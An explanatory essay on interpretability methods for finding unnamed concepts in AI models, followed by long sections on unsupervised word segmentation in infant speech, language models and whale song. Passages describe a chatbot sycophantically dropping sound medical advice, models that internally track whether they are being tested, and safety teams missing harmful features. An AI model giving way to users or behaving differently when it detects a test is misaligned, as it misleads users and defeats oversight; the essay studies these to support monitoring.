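# Finding safety-relevant concepts in AI models that humans have not yet named

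## What it means for a model to have a concept without a human name

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers specify how a language model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to find that out afterwards by measurement. They usually start from an idea that people already have, such as truth, refusal or flattery, and look for its counterpart in the network. But a network trained to predict text or win at chess may also rely on distinctions that nobody would think to look for, some of which may have no word in any language. If a danger depended on such a distinction, the people overseeing the AI system would not know to test for it.

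### Reading a network's activity

Suppose a patient tells a medical chatbot that he fainted at home this morning, and the chatbot advises him to go to hospital. He objects that it was probably stress, and the chatbot agrees and drops its advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a similar invented case to illustrate sycophancy, which means abandoning a sound answer to please the user.

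As the model processes the conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes these lists as all there is between the words that go into a model and the words that come out. A list of d numbers is also a point in a space of d dimensions, so researchers can describe activations in terms of distance and direction.

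A single number in an activation often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for a *feature*, a direction in activation space that they treat as standing for one concept. If φ is the direction and h the activation, the product φᵀh measures how strongly the feature is present. In the chatbot, the feature would be a direction along which activations shift when the model is about to give way. Barez and colleagues require that the feature's strength predict when the concept is present, and that changing the feature change the model's behaviour. Treating a concept as a single direction is a useful simplification. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of the days of the week, which language models lay out on a circle.

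The usual way to find a feature for sycophancy is to train a *probe*. Researchers collect conversations, label each one "gave way" or "held firm", and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new conversations, and much better than a probe trained on random labels, the activations contain information about whether the chatbot gave way. The model may not use that information, which researchers can test by *steering*. They subtract the average activation for texts that give way from the average for texts that hold firm, add the result to the activations while the model writes, and see whether the chatbot now stands by its advice.

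A *sparse autoencoder* works without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary D. For an activation h it computes a list of weights z, most of them zero, and its training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, with λ setting the balance. Each column of D is a candidate feature. The formula doesn't refer to meaning, and Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that unreadable directions would satisfy it just as well. A person or another model labels each feature later by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they share.

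The two tools differ in whether researchers must already know the concept. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes tasks where a known concept is the input from tasks where the concept is the output researchers hope to get. A probe is for the first kind of task. It can test only for the concept its makers chose to label, and its results can hide the fact that they chose the wrong one. Suppose the chatbot gives in only when the user has offered his own explanation, such as stress. A sycophancy probe would pick up whatever part of that pattern overlaps with the labels, and its makers would go on calling the result sycophancy.

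*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) identifies the same limit in every method that relies on a fixed list of concepts. Pierucci and colleagues extend the concern to interpretability research as a whole, suggesting that its repeated findings of familiar ideas inside models may reflect the methods more than the models. Methods without labels only partly avoid this problem, because researchers commonly judge their output by whether somebody can give it a sensible label.

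### Two overlapping sets

A diagram that the researcher Been Kim drew in 2022 has shaped much of the discussion since. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, reproduces it. The diagram has two overlapping circles, H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. Nearly all interpretability work studies the overlap, which contains the knowledge both have. H − M is the knowledge only people have, and M − H is the knowledge only the machine has.

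The usual example of something in M − H is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised Lee and the commentators. The example is suggestive, but people observed only the move. They inferred that a general, reusable idea lay behind it, and nobody has yet said what that idea was.

What it means for a model to have an unnamed concept depends largely on how one defines a concept. Schut and colleagues define it as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task, contains nothing irrelevant, and can be taught to another agent. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct unit of information that can be recognised again in other contexts, and they explicitly say that it need not have a natural human description. They add that concepts that matter to a model's computation but match no human category remain underexplored.

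The overlap between human and machine concepts is less exact than the drawing makes it look. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They prefer to call the model's concept sentiment<sub>M</sub>, with M for machine. It overlaps with what people call sentiment but probably differs from it in systematic ways that the familiar word hides. On this view, almost every concept in the overlap would show such differences if examined carefully, and the division between known and unknown concepts is a matter of degree.

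### Three grades of "unnamed"

Some concepts are easy to name, but nobody has thought to look for them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian although nothing in the prompt suggested it. Šekrst and Geld recount that researchers noticed this while reading automatically generated English descriptions of the model's activations, and traced it to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Hardly anyone would have thought to build a probe for "the user is Russian". Such a concept is not strictly unnamed, but a list of ready-made tests would still miss it.

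Other concepts have no word but can be explained in a paragraph. Many words in one human language have no equivalent in another. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time and through shared experience, sometimes mixed with hate. The English word "affection" is a poor translation. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a machine counterpart, a unit that, when active, makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain letter. People would have no use for this concept, but it can be stated completely in one sentence. The chess concepts that Schut's group extracted from AlphaZero seem to belong here too, since grandmasters could learn them from example positions.

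The last possibility is a distinction that no available description captures, which Pierucci and colleagues call a xeno-representation. They imagine a single feature that responds in the same way to a false promise in conversation, music that departs from the ending it had built toward, an exception that overturns the usual reading of a law, and a branch near the end of a computer program that changes its result. "Violated expectation" roughly describes what these cases share, but the model might group them by something more exact.

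One argument that a model could have concepts without human names relies on counting. A description is a finite string of symbols, and there are only countably many of those. A property of a network's internal states is a set of states, and if there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are uncountably many such sets. Some properties would therefore have no description. A real network, however, computes with finite precision, so it has a finite number N of states and 2ᴺ properties. Each property could in principle be described, but most of the descriptions would be too long for anyone to read.

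The argument is sound but settles very little. Nearly all of those sets are arbitrary groupings that no model ever uses, as Pierucci and colleagues stress, and the same count would hold for the temperatures of a thermostat. Whether training ever produces a *useful* distinction that people cannot grasp is an empirical question, and so far every example is hypothetical. Such a distinction would also be hard to recognise, because repeated failures to describe it may mean only that the describers were not good enough. In practice, then, "beyond description" can only mean that nobody has managed to describe it yet.

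### Real units and readable ones

A method that searches without labels picks out pieces of a model's activity, called *units*, before anyone knows whether they mean anything. Researchers then have two separate tasks for each unit. *Validation* means showing that the unit is real, meaning that it is stable, is used by the model, and is not an artefact of the method. *Interpretation* means explaining what the unit stands for, in words or examples that let people predict when it appears and what it does.

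Researchers need to validate the features they find. When they train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary most. This is a problem for finding unnamed concepts, because one might expect to find something strange among the rare features. For features that do recur, the survey recommends three tests by intervention: whether removing the feature removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect matches the supposed concept without affecting others.

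Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment by Anthropic researchers that shows what a successful test looks like. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and a feature associated with Texas becomes active as it works out the answer. When the researchers suppressed that feature and replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had meant something other than Texas, there would be no reason to expect the swap to produce that city. A limitation is that the features came from a substitute network that imitates parts of the model, although the answer came from the model itself.

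Interpretation has a weaker record. Feldhus and Kopf report on an early project in which GPT-4 described 307,200 neurons of another language model, GPT-2 XL. The project scored each description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Newer tools write much better prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model puts an activation into English and another rebuilds the activation from that text. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations capture roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

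Šekrst and Geld object that this success shows only that the text is sufficient to *identify* the activation, much as a file number identifies a patient but contains no diagnosis. Their best example is models that can tell a test from real use. Several interventions confirm that some internal state tracks the difference, so the unit passes validation. The English text describes this state as the model's belief that it is being tested, but a state that registered only artificial wording, or the typical layout of a benchmark, would have responded to the same interventions in the same way.

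An overseer needs evidence that the model uses a unit and evidence that people understand what the unit represents. If the model uses a unit that nobody understands, staff can still watch it, stop the model when it becomes active, and call for review, but they cannot tell the reviewer whether the model was planning something or doing legitimate work in an unusual way. A fluent description of a unit the model does not use is probably worse, because it gives people unfounded confidence and triggers no alarm. Barez and colleagues describe how a safety team could make a related mistake. The team examines the thousand features whose labels sound most relevant to malice, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer, while a feature with a harmless-sounding label causes the harm.

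### Whether the existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues think that part of the remedy is to coin words. They treat interpretability as a problem of communication between two parties who divide up the world differently. This difference is their premise, and they illustrate it more than they prove it. From it they derive the need for *neologisms*, which may be new words for machine concepts that people should learn or for human concepts that machines should learn. (As a proof of concept they trained a few such words into a language model.)

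Much of the case for coining new words concerns the level of detail. A full record of a network's arithmetic is exact, but nobody understands the network by reading it. "AlphaZero does not mind giving up pieces for a better position" is easy to understand but too coarse to help people control the program or decide whether to trust it. Successful words have a level of detail between these extremes. There is no word for the exact placement of the chairs around one particular table, since nobody would use it twice, and only a few words are as vague as "thing". A new word has to be both reusable and informative, as should an account of a model. An unfamiliar word also keeps its users alert, whereas "sentiment" or "safety" would encourage them to assume that they already know what they have found.

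A concept without a human name may still be describable in ordinary language, though perhaps only at length. People often extend their knowledge by combining old words into longer descriptions, and there seems to be no reason why a machine's concepts should be different. Hewitt and colleagues concede much of this objection to coining new words, but argue that brevity matters. If people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one, conversation would be much slower, and nobody would arrive at "houseboat" or "courthouse", because short words are easier to combine than long descriptions.

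Given that concession, the paper's title is stronger than its argument supports. The argument does make a good case for a weaker thesis, that new words can save readers effort. If a safety report has to relate five concepts that each take eighty words to describe, the reader must hold four hundred words in mind before learning anything about how they relate. A coined word has to be defined only once and shortens every later mention, so it is worth coining only for concepts that recur. The point about detail also holds, since a feature's coordinates describe it completely in ordinary numerals without helping the reader understand it. Pierucci's group would reject the concession, but until somebody produces a xeno-representation, only the weaker thesis has evidence behind it. A new word doesn't bring understanding by itself either. Hewitt and colleagues say that a neologism works only for something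 just beyond what people already grasp.

Another objection is that the gap will close without help, since larger models share more and more with their human users. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will widen it. They need not, because, as Schut and colleagues observe, superhuman performance can come from computing power as well as from new knowledge, and only new knowledge calls for new concepts. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture connected with Erdős's unit-distance problem, and outside mathematicians were able to check and analyse the argument. A model can evidently produce results beyond what people had achieved in terms that people understand, whatever its internal activity looked like.

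Before anyone can name a new unit, someone must find it without a label to search by. Speech researchers have faced this problem for decades, because spoken words have no reliable gaps between them. They have developed two criteria that don't depend on meaning. One places a boundary where the next element becomes hard to predict. The other selects the set of pieces that gives the shortest description of the whole record. Do such criteria recover the units that a speaker, an animal or a network really uses, or only patterns that happen to repeat? And when they identify a unit that has no name, how can people check it and use it?

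## Finding words in speech without a dictionary

A transcript of speech shows where the words begin and end, even though the sound does not. Researchers can delete the spaces from a transcript, have a method put the boundaries back, and count how many are right. The original boundaries are a *gold standard*, a known correct answer. With this standard, researchers can use speech to learn how far to trust the two criteria before applying them where nobody knows the answer.

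Most cues to word boundaries are useful only to a learner who already knows some words. About 90% of English content words in conversation begin with a stressed syllable, but an infant needs to know a number of English words to discover this, and other languages have different patterns. Words spoken in isolation are of limited help because a beginner cannot tell from an utterance's length whether it is a single word. Gambell and Yang (2005), in *Word Segmentation*, point out that "I see" is two words while the longer "spaghetti" is one. Predictability is an attractive cue because a learner can measure it before knowing any words.

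### Dips in predictability

The *transitional probability* from syllable A to syllable B is the proportion of A's occurrences that B follows:

TP(A→B) = frequency of AB / frequency of A

In "pretty baby", the step from "pre" to "ty" is fairly predictable. The step from "ty" to "ba" is not, since many different words can follow "pretty". The *dip rule* therefore places a boundary wherever the transitional probability is lower than at the steps just before and just after. For four syllables A, B, C and D, it places one between B and C if

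TP(A→B) > TP(B→C) < TP(C→D)

The same idea works with *surprisal*, which *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) defines as the negative logarithm of a unit's probability given what came before. An event that is certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, and one with a probability of one third has about 1.58 bits, so a dip in probability is a peak in surprisal. Transitional probability in its simplest form uses only the preceding syllable, while surprisal can be calculated with any predictor, including a neural network that takes a long context into account.

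Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether infants can use such information when they have nothing else. They invented a language of four words, such as *bidaku*, *padoti*, *golabu* and *tupiro*, and had a speech synthesiser read 180 words in random order for two minutes, in a monotone and without pauses. Each syllable occurred in only one word, so the next syllable inside a word was certain. At the end of a word, any of the three other words could follow. Part of the stream, with its transitional probabilities, looks like this:

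bi –1→ da –1→ ku –⅓→ pa –1→ do –1→ ti –⅓→ go –1→ la –1→ bu

The dip rule divides this stream perfectly. To test whether infants also divide it into words, the experimenters played the stream to 24 eight-month-olds. They then repeated single three-syllable strings, each for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. Half of the strings were words of the language, and half were "nonwords", which contained familiar syllables in an order that had never occurred in the stream. The infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the nonwords, which suggests that the nonwords sounded new to them.

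To produce that result, the infants only needed to remember the order of syllables. A harder version with another 24 infants compared words with "part-words", made of the last syllable of one word and the first two of the next, such as *kupado*. The infants had heard these part-words too, but they still listened longer to them than to the words (7.60 seconds against 6.77). The differences in both experiments were statistically significant, although they were under a second and are averages over a group.

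Each word occurred about 45 times in the stream and each part-word only about 15 times, so infants could have told them apart by frequency alone. The same three researchers addressed this in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (Aslin, Saffran and Newport, 1998) by making two of the four words twice as frequent as the others. A part-word that spanned two common words then occurred as often as a rare word, but contained a lower transitional probability. They concluded that infants compute transitional probabilities. In *Statistical learning* (2025), Aslin and Saffran stand by this conclusion and add that learners can also use the frequency of syllable pairs. They acknowledge that a learner could compute an unlimited number of other statistics, so something must restrict which ones infants consider. The syllable was the obvious element to count in these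 experiments, but a researcher who studies an unfamiliar system has to choose the elements as well as the statistics.

### The rule on real English

Every word in the invented language had three syllables. Gambell and Yang tested the dip rule on real speech from adults to English-speaking children, using transcripts from a standard research collection. They looked up each word's pronunciation, divided it into syllables, and removed the spaces between words but kept the breaks between utterances. The result was 226,178 words and 263,660 syllables. They calculated transitional probabilities from all of this material and applied the rule to the same material, so every pair of syllables already had a known probability.

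They scored the result by *precision*, the proportion of proposed words that are correct, and *recall*, the proportion of actual words that the method finds. If a method divides "the dog ran" into "thedog" and "ran", its precision is one half and its recall is one third. The dip rule achieved a precision of 41.6% and a recall of 23.3%.

This happens because English words addressed to children are short. The collection averages under 1.2 syllables per word, and a one-syllable word is followed by another 85% of the time. In "do you see it", every gap between syllables is a word boundary. To separate "you" from the words around it, the gaps on both sides would have to be dips. But a dip has to be lower than the values on both sides of it, so two neighbouring gaps can never both be dips. The rule therefore cannot pick out a one-syllable word in the middle of an utterance, whatever the probabilities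 are.

More data would not help with this, and Gambell and Yang found that the probabilities barely changed after the first 100,000 syllables. The result shows that this way of turning transitional probabilities into boundaries fails to use much of the information they contain about English words.

Placing a boundary wherever the probability falls below a fixed threshold removes the restriction, because neighbouring gaps can then both qualify. A rule of this kind also appears in the study of whale song. In 2005, the psychologist Daniel Swingley instead used thresholds to select words directly. He ranked single syllables, pairs and triples by frequency, and also ranked pairs by mutual information, which measures how much more often two syllables occur together than they would by chance. He counted an item as a word if it was above a percentile cutoff on every relevant ranking, so a frequent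 single syllable could count as a word without a dip in probability around it.

Swingley reported high precision for some cutoffs. Gambell and Yang, who have a competing proposal, estimate from his graphs that at most about 30% of his three-syllable words were right and that he found at most 22% to 27% of the distinct words in his material. Their own recall figure counts every occurrence of a word, so it is not directly comparable with their estimate of his. They also ask how an infant would know where to set the cutoff. Precision depends on the cutoff, and choosing the best one seems to require already knowing some correct words.

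Gambell and Yang's own remedy is a constraint from linguistics, that a word has at most one main stress. Two adjacent stressed syllables must therefore have a boundary between them, and the learner needs the dip rule only where unstressed syllables separate two stressed ones. Gambell and Yang also tried learners that used no transitional probabilities. These kept a list of words already found and subtracted them from new utterances, so that a child who knows "big" can get "snake" out of "bigsnake". Where neither stress nor known words determined the boundaries, one version skipped the stretch and another guessed.

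| Learner tested by Gambell and Yang | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dip rule alone | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Stress constraint, with the dip rule where stress leaves doubt | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Stress constraint and known words, skipping doubtful stretches | 85.9% | 89.9% |
| Stress constraint and known words, guessing in doubtful stretches | 95.9% | 93.4% |

Guessing works so well because there are rarely more than a few syllables to choose from. The high scores should be discounted somewhat, because the stress marks came from a pronouncing dictionary, and Gambell and Yang acknowledge that speakers may drop some of these stresses in casual speech. In a collection where most words are a single syllable, a reliable stress mark on each word would nearly reveal the word boundaries. Still, one correct fact about how words are built improved the results far more than additional data could have,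 though someone analysing an unfamiliar system usually has no such fact to start from.

### The shortest description

The dip rule decides about one gap at a time. The other criterion judges a whole set of units together, by how briefly one can write down the data with their help. The *description length* of a set of data X under a dictionary of units D is

L(D) + L(X | D)

where L(D) is the number of bits needed to write down the dictionary and L(X | D) the number needed to write the data using its entries. This is a *two-part code*. A larger dictionary usually shortens the second part and always lengthens the first, so a unit belongs in the dictionary only if it saves more than it costs.

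A text of 200 letters from an alphabet of eight takes 200 × 3 = 600 bits, because three bits are enough to distinguish eight letters. If one string of three letters occurs 20 times, we can store it as a new symbol. Its dictionary entry takes 3 × 3 = 9 bits. In the text, 20 symbols replace 60 letters, which leaves 160 symbols. There are now nine different symbols, so each takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The total is 160 × 3.17 + 9, or about 516 bits, which is 84 fewer than before.

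If the string occurs only 3 times, the text shrinks to 194 symbols and the total is 194 × 3.17 + 9, or about 624 bits. Storing the string now makes the description longer, mainly because every other symbol in the text has become slightly more expensive. With these figures the string has to occur at least seven times to be worth storing. Nobody had to choose that threshold, because it follows from the length of the text, the size of the alphabet and the length of the string. (Practical versions also give frequent units shorter codes.)

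Short words cause no special difficulty here, since a one-syllable word is simply a short dictionary entry. The criterion also has an interpretation in terms of probability. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on something with probability p, so the total can be written as

−log₂ p(D) − log₂ p(X | D)

and the dictionary with the shortest description is also the most probable one given the data. The choice of code thus amounts to a set of assumptions about which dictionaries are likely and how speakers combine words.

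Michael Brent and Timothy Cartwright applied the principle to speech addressed to children in *Distributional Regularity and Phonotactic Constraints Are Useful for Segmentation* (1996). Their program generated one candidate dictionary after another, calculated the description length of the whole collection under each, and stopped when it could find no improvement. Brent's *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* (1999) restated the problem in terms of probability and made the search much faster. Gambell and Yang report that its precision and recall were between 70% and 80%, compared with 40% to 50% for most competing programs. They doubt that an infant could carry out such a search over everything she has heard. That is a fair objection to the method as a theory of how infants learn, but it matters little if the goal is only to find the units.

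Carl de Marcken's thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (1996) dealt with a different difficulty, that recurring strings exist at several levels. "Good morning" is frequent enough to be worth storing, but so are "good" and "morning". De Marcken let dictionary entries consist of other entries. His program could store "good morning" as a combination of two words, and each word as a combination of smaller pieces, so it did not have to choose one level as the right one. Someone who wants a list of words from such a dictionary still has to choose a level, and description length alone does not determine which level people would call words.

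Sharon Goldwater, Thomas Griffiths and Mark Johnson showed in *A Bayesian Framework for Word Segmentation* (2009) that the words a model finds depend heavily on the assumptions built into it. One of their two models was built on the assumption that speakers choose each word independently of the one before, and it tended to join frequent pairs, such as "what's that", into single words.

For example, suppose that "what's" makes up 1% of all words and "that" 2%. If the words are independent, writing "what's that" takes −log₂ 0.01 − log₂ 0.02, or about 12.3 bits. But the pair is much more common than independence would predict. If it makes up 0.5% of the material, a single dictionary entry for it takes −log₂ 0.005, or about 7.6 bits, which saves almost 5 bits each time the pair occurs. The model can represent that the two words tend to occur together only by making them one word.

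Their other model predicted each word from the one before. If "that" follows "what's" half of the time, it takes only one bit to encode there, and the two separate words take 6.6 + 1 = 7.6 bits, so joining them no longer saves any. This model recovered the words considerably better. Goldwater and her colleagues also found that, if words are assumed to be independent, the segmentation with the joined words was more probable than the correct one. Earlier programs with the same assumption had scored well partly because their searches missed the segmentation that was best by their own criterion, so a better search would have made their results worse.

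The same mistake could happen with any system whose units are unknown. A method based on description length returns whatever regularities the rest of the model does not explain, and some of these may be relations between units. Researchers can catch the mistake in English by checking the results against the gold standard, but without one, a joined pair would look like a newly discovered unit.

### Whether the learner has stored a word

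So far, a unit has counted as correct if it matches a word in the transcript, but a match does not show that the learner treats the unit as a word. An infant who listens longer to *kupado* than to *bidaku* has noticed that *kupado* was less probable. She may have stored *bidaku* as an item to which she can later attach a meaning, or she may know only that "da" usually follows "bi" and "ku" usually follows "da".

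Graf Estes, Evans and colleagues (2007), in *Can Infants Map Meaning to Newly Segmented Words?*, tested this with an object-labeling task. They played 28 seventeen-month-olds two and a half minutes of an artificial language with two-syllable words such as *timay* and *dobu*. They then showed each infant two unfamiliar objects on a screen, each with its own spoken label, until the infant's interest declined. After that, they swapped the labels on some trials. Infants who had learned the original pairings should look longer on those trials.

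For half of the infants, the labels were words from the language, and these infants looked longer after a swap (11 of 14 showed the effect). For the other half, the labels were new combinations of the familiar syllables, and only 5 of 14 showed the effect. A second experiment compared words with part-words that had occurred equally often, 90 times each. The transitional probability was 1 inside the words and 0.5 inside the part-words. Infants learned the words as labels but not the part-words, so familiarity alone cannot explain the difference. The groups were small, but the experiment connects the statistics to an ordinary use of words, which is labeling things.

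*The specificity of sequential statistical learning* (Endress and de Seyssel, 2025) offers another explanation. In the first phase, the infants may have learned only which syllables tend to follow which. That knowledge would then have made *timay* easier to process, and so to learn, when the experimenter presented it on its own, with a clear beginning and end that the infants did not have to find themselves. The results of Graf Estes and colleagues are compatible with both explanations, because the experimenter presented every label on its own.

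Adults can answer more direct questions. In 2009, Ansgar Endress and Jacques Mehler tested them with what they called *phantom words*. Participants heard words such as *tazepi*, *mizeru* and *tanoru*. The experimenters had derived all three from *tazeru*, which participants never heard. Every pair of syllables in *tazeru*, including the first and last, is as strongly associated as the pairs in the real words. Listeners should therefore prefer the real words if they have stored whole words, but not if they know only the pairs. Over several experiments, 161 participants preferred real words to phantom words only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

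This counted against *chunking* models, in which a learner stores candidate pieces and keeps those that prove useful, without calculating transitional probabilities. As it goes along, the model MDLChunker stores a new chunk only if doing so shortens the total description length. Another model, PARSER, cuts the stream more or less at random and drops pieces that do not recur. *Beyond transitional probability computations* (Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat, 2012) reports simulations in which both models distinguished words from phantom words after ten or fewer repetitions of each word. Human participants had failed to do so after at least 75 repetitions, and in one experiment after 600.

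Perruchet, who helped create PARSER, and Poulin-Charronnat repeated the human experiment and got a different result. After five minutes of listening, their participants chose real words over phantom words about 60% to 63% of the time in each of three experiments. The researchers could not find a procedural reason for the difference. Their best guess is that the original Italian participants had trouble with a synthetic voice built from French speech sounds, whereas their own participants were French.

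Their data fit neither theory neatly. A listener who knew only pairs of syllables should not have been able to reject phantom words. But a chunking model predicts that listeners would reject phantom words at least as easily as part-words, because they had never heard a phantom word. Participants instead found phantom words harder to reject, choosing words over part-words about 72% of the time and over phantom words only about 60% of the time. Endress and de Seyssel regard this as incompatible with current chunking models. Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat reply that the models describe what people store, not how they answer a test. People find an invented word like "potention" hard to reject because it resembles "potential" and "intention", even though they have both of those words in memory.

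A listener could also reject phantom words without storing words as units. After *taze* the stream always continued with *pi*, never *ru*, so a listener who predicted each syllable from the previous two would find *tazeru* odd. Taken alone, this account has the same defect as chunking, since Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat calculate that such a listener should find part-words less surprising than phantom words. Strong knowledge of pairs combined with weaker knowledge of longer sequences would fit the pattern. A preference for real words over phantom words therefore doesn't prove that listeners store words as units.

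Endress and de Seyssel took the most direct approach and asked people what they remembered. Adults heard the kind of stream that Saffran and colleagues had used, with each word repeated 90 times over about four minutes. After counting backwards for 30 seconds, they wrote or said the words they could recall. Other participants heard the same words with a silence of about a fifth of a second after each. Endress and de Seyssel analyzed only participants who scored at least 50% on a later recognition test, since they were the most likely to have learned something.

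In the larger, online version, 56 people heard the continuous stream. Their responses reflected its statistics, with an average transitional probability of 0.38, against 0.08 for random syllables. But 70% of the people produced neither a word nor a part-word, and the rest were about as likely to produce part-words as words. Of the 56 who heard the version with silences, 39 produced words and none produced part-words, so the task itself was not too hard. The people who heard the continuous stream seemed to have learned which syllables tended to follow which, but not where the words began.

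The experiment shows that people can be sensitive to word boundaries without stored words, even if they choose the right words when offered a choice. It doesn't rule out that statistics can lead to stored words. Free recall is a demanding test, because people can recognise many things that they can't produce, and four minutes is very little compared with the months over which an infant hears her language. Endress and de Seyssel also built a simple network that only strengthens connections between syllables heard close together. For most settings, it responded more strongly to whole units than to parts of units, a pattern that other researchers had taken as evidence for stored chunks.

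A boundary that matches the gold standard shows that the speech stream has structure at that point and, if the learner reacts to it, that the learner is sensitive to that structure. It does not show that the learner uses the stretch between two boundaries as one item. That requires further tests, such as whether the learner can recall the stretch or learn a label for it. Likewise, researchers who find that a neural network's activity changes at a boundary have not yet shown that the network uses the stretch between boundaries as one unit.

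### Boundaries from a language model's errors

Researchers can measure a language model's predictions directly, whereas they have to infer what a human listener expected. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next letter in text without spaces, and noticed that its error rose at the start of each word and fell as the word went on. Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, turned this observation into a test across 31 languages. They trained small versions of GPT-2 to predict the next phoneme (a single speech sound) in transcripts of speech that children hear. They removed the boundaries between words but kept those between utterances.

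At each position they extracted four possible cues to word boundaries: the surprisal of the next phoneme, the entropy of the model's prediction (how uncertain it was before seeing that phoneme), the rank of the actual phoneme among the model's guesses, and the probability the model gave to the utterance ending there. They then placed boundaries at peaks in a cue, at values above a threshold, or at sharp rises from the previous position. The last two rules are not entirely unsupervised, because each has one setting that must be learned from correct boundaries.

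Like the dip rule, the peak rule cannot place two boundaries next to each other. In "can I help you", the word "I" is a single phoneme, so the rule cannot mark both its start and its end. Yet for English, peaks worked better than the other two rules. Gambell and Yang's result probably differs because it came from sequences of syllables rather than phonemes. Most English words in speech to children are one syllable long, but few are one phoneme long, so neighbouring boundaries are common between syllables and rare between phonemes.

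Goriely and Buttery scored the boundaries by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 100. They also scored untrained models, whose cues vary at random, and these got between 20 for Quechua and 55 for Cantonese. Words in the collection average 2.4 phonemes in Cantonese and 6.2 in Quechua, so a boundary placed at random is much more likely to be right in Cantonese. Without this comparison, an F1 of 55 might look like a partial success. The trained models did significantly better than the untrained ones in every language, and about 180,000 words of training were enough for most of the improvement.

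The untrained models also showed that a probe can score above chance even when the model has learned nothing about words. The researchers trained a probe to detect whether a phoneme was the last in its word, using equal numbers of final and non-final phonemes, so chance should have been 50%. For untrained models, its accuracy ranged from 51% in French to 68% in Italian, where four vowels end 84% of words and the probe could do well just by recognising them. Here too, training the models significantly improved the probe's accuracy in all 31 languages, which suggests that they keep track of word boundaries although nobody marked any for them.

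The most successful of the four cues was the probability of an utterance ending, which did best in 17 of 31 languages for the smallest models and in 12 of 17 for the next size up. Surprisal did best in 9 of the 31 languages for the smallest models and in none for the larger ones. The end of an utterance is always the end of a word, so a model that learns which sounds come before a pause also learns something about how words end. This cue therefore relied on some word boundaries that were already in the data.

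Even with a transcript, the correct word boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Goriely and Buttery took theirs from spelling. They note that young children may treat a predictable phrase as one item, and that an unsupervised method may find meaningful parts of words. Kiegeland and colleagues give a Mandarin sentence that can mean either that the auction of ping-pong balls is over or that the ping-pong bats have sold out, depending on which word one character belongs to. They argue that researchers should choose the unit of analysis to suit their question, rather than simply use the pieces into which a language model divides its text.

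Goriely and Buttery also tested units that did not have to match words. Language models usually read text in pieces built by joining symbols that often appear next to each other. Goriely and Buttery instead joined neighbouring phonemes when a trained model gave a low probability that the utterance would end between them, then trained a new model on the resulting pieces. The new model scored 84.4 at telling real words from invented ones, compared with 71.2 for a model that used standard pieces, and 85.6 compared with 74.7 on a test of syntax. On a broader test of grammar the gain was small, from 71.7 to 72.6. The experiment was brief, with one model for each method, but comparing sets of units by how well a model learns with them requires no list of correct words.

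## Segmenting whale song, where no one knows the right answer

Humpback whales sing long sequences of groans, moans, whistles, barks, shrieks and squeaks, and they learn their songs from one another. Biologists describe the songs as a hierarchy in which sound elements make up phrases, a repeated phrase forms a theme, and several themes make a song. But people drew these divisions and can't check with the whales whether they are right, so researchers have no gold standard for calculating the precision or recall of a segmentation. They can still test whether a method finds more in the song than it would in noise, and whether the resulting units have the properties they would expect of real units.

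### Cutting where the probability falls sharply

Arnon and Kirby (2024), in *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, describe a method that they used on sequences of coloured lights before turning to whales. Like the dip rule for speech, it starts from transitional probabilities, but it estimates the probability of each element from the two before it:

TP(AB→C) = frequency of ABC / frequency of AB

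With only four colours, a single preceding colour would give a very coarse context. Using all the preceding colours would leave too few examples of each context, since there were only 60 sequences at a time.

The next step is to divide each probability by the previous one. For four elements A, B, C and D, the method places a boundary between C and D if

TP(BC→D) / TP(AB→C) < threshold

In one sequence, the probability fell from 0.35 to 0.13. The ratio, 0.37, was below the threshold of 0.425, so the method cut there. A ratio also picks up falls that a fixed limit on the probability would miss. For example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.4 is sharp, even though 0.4 is not especially low.

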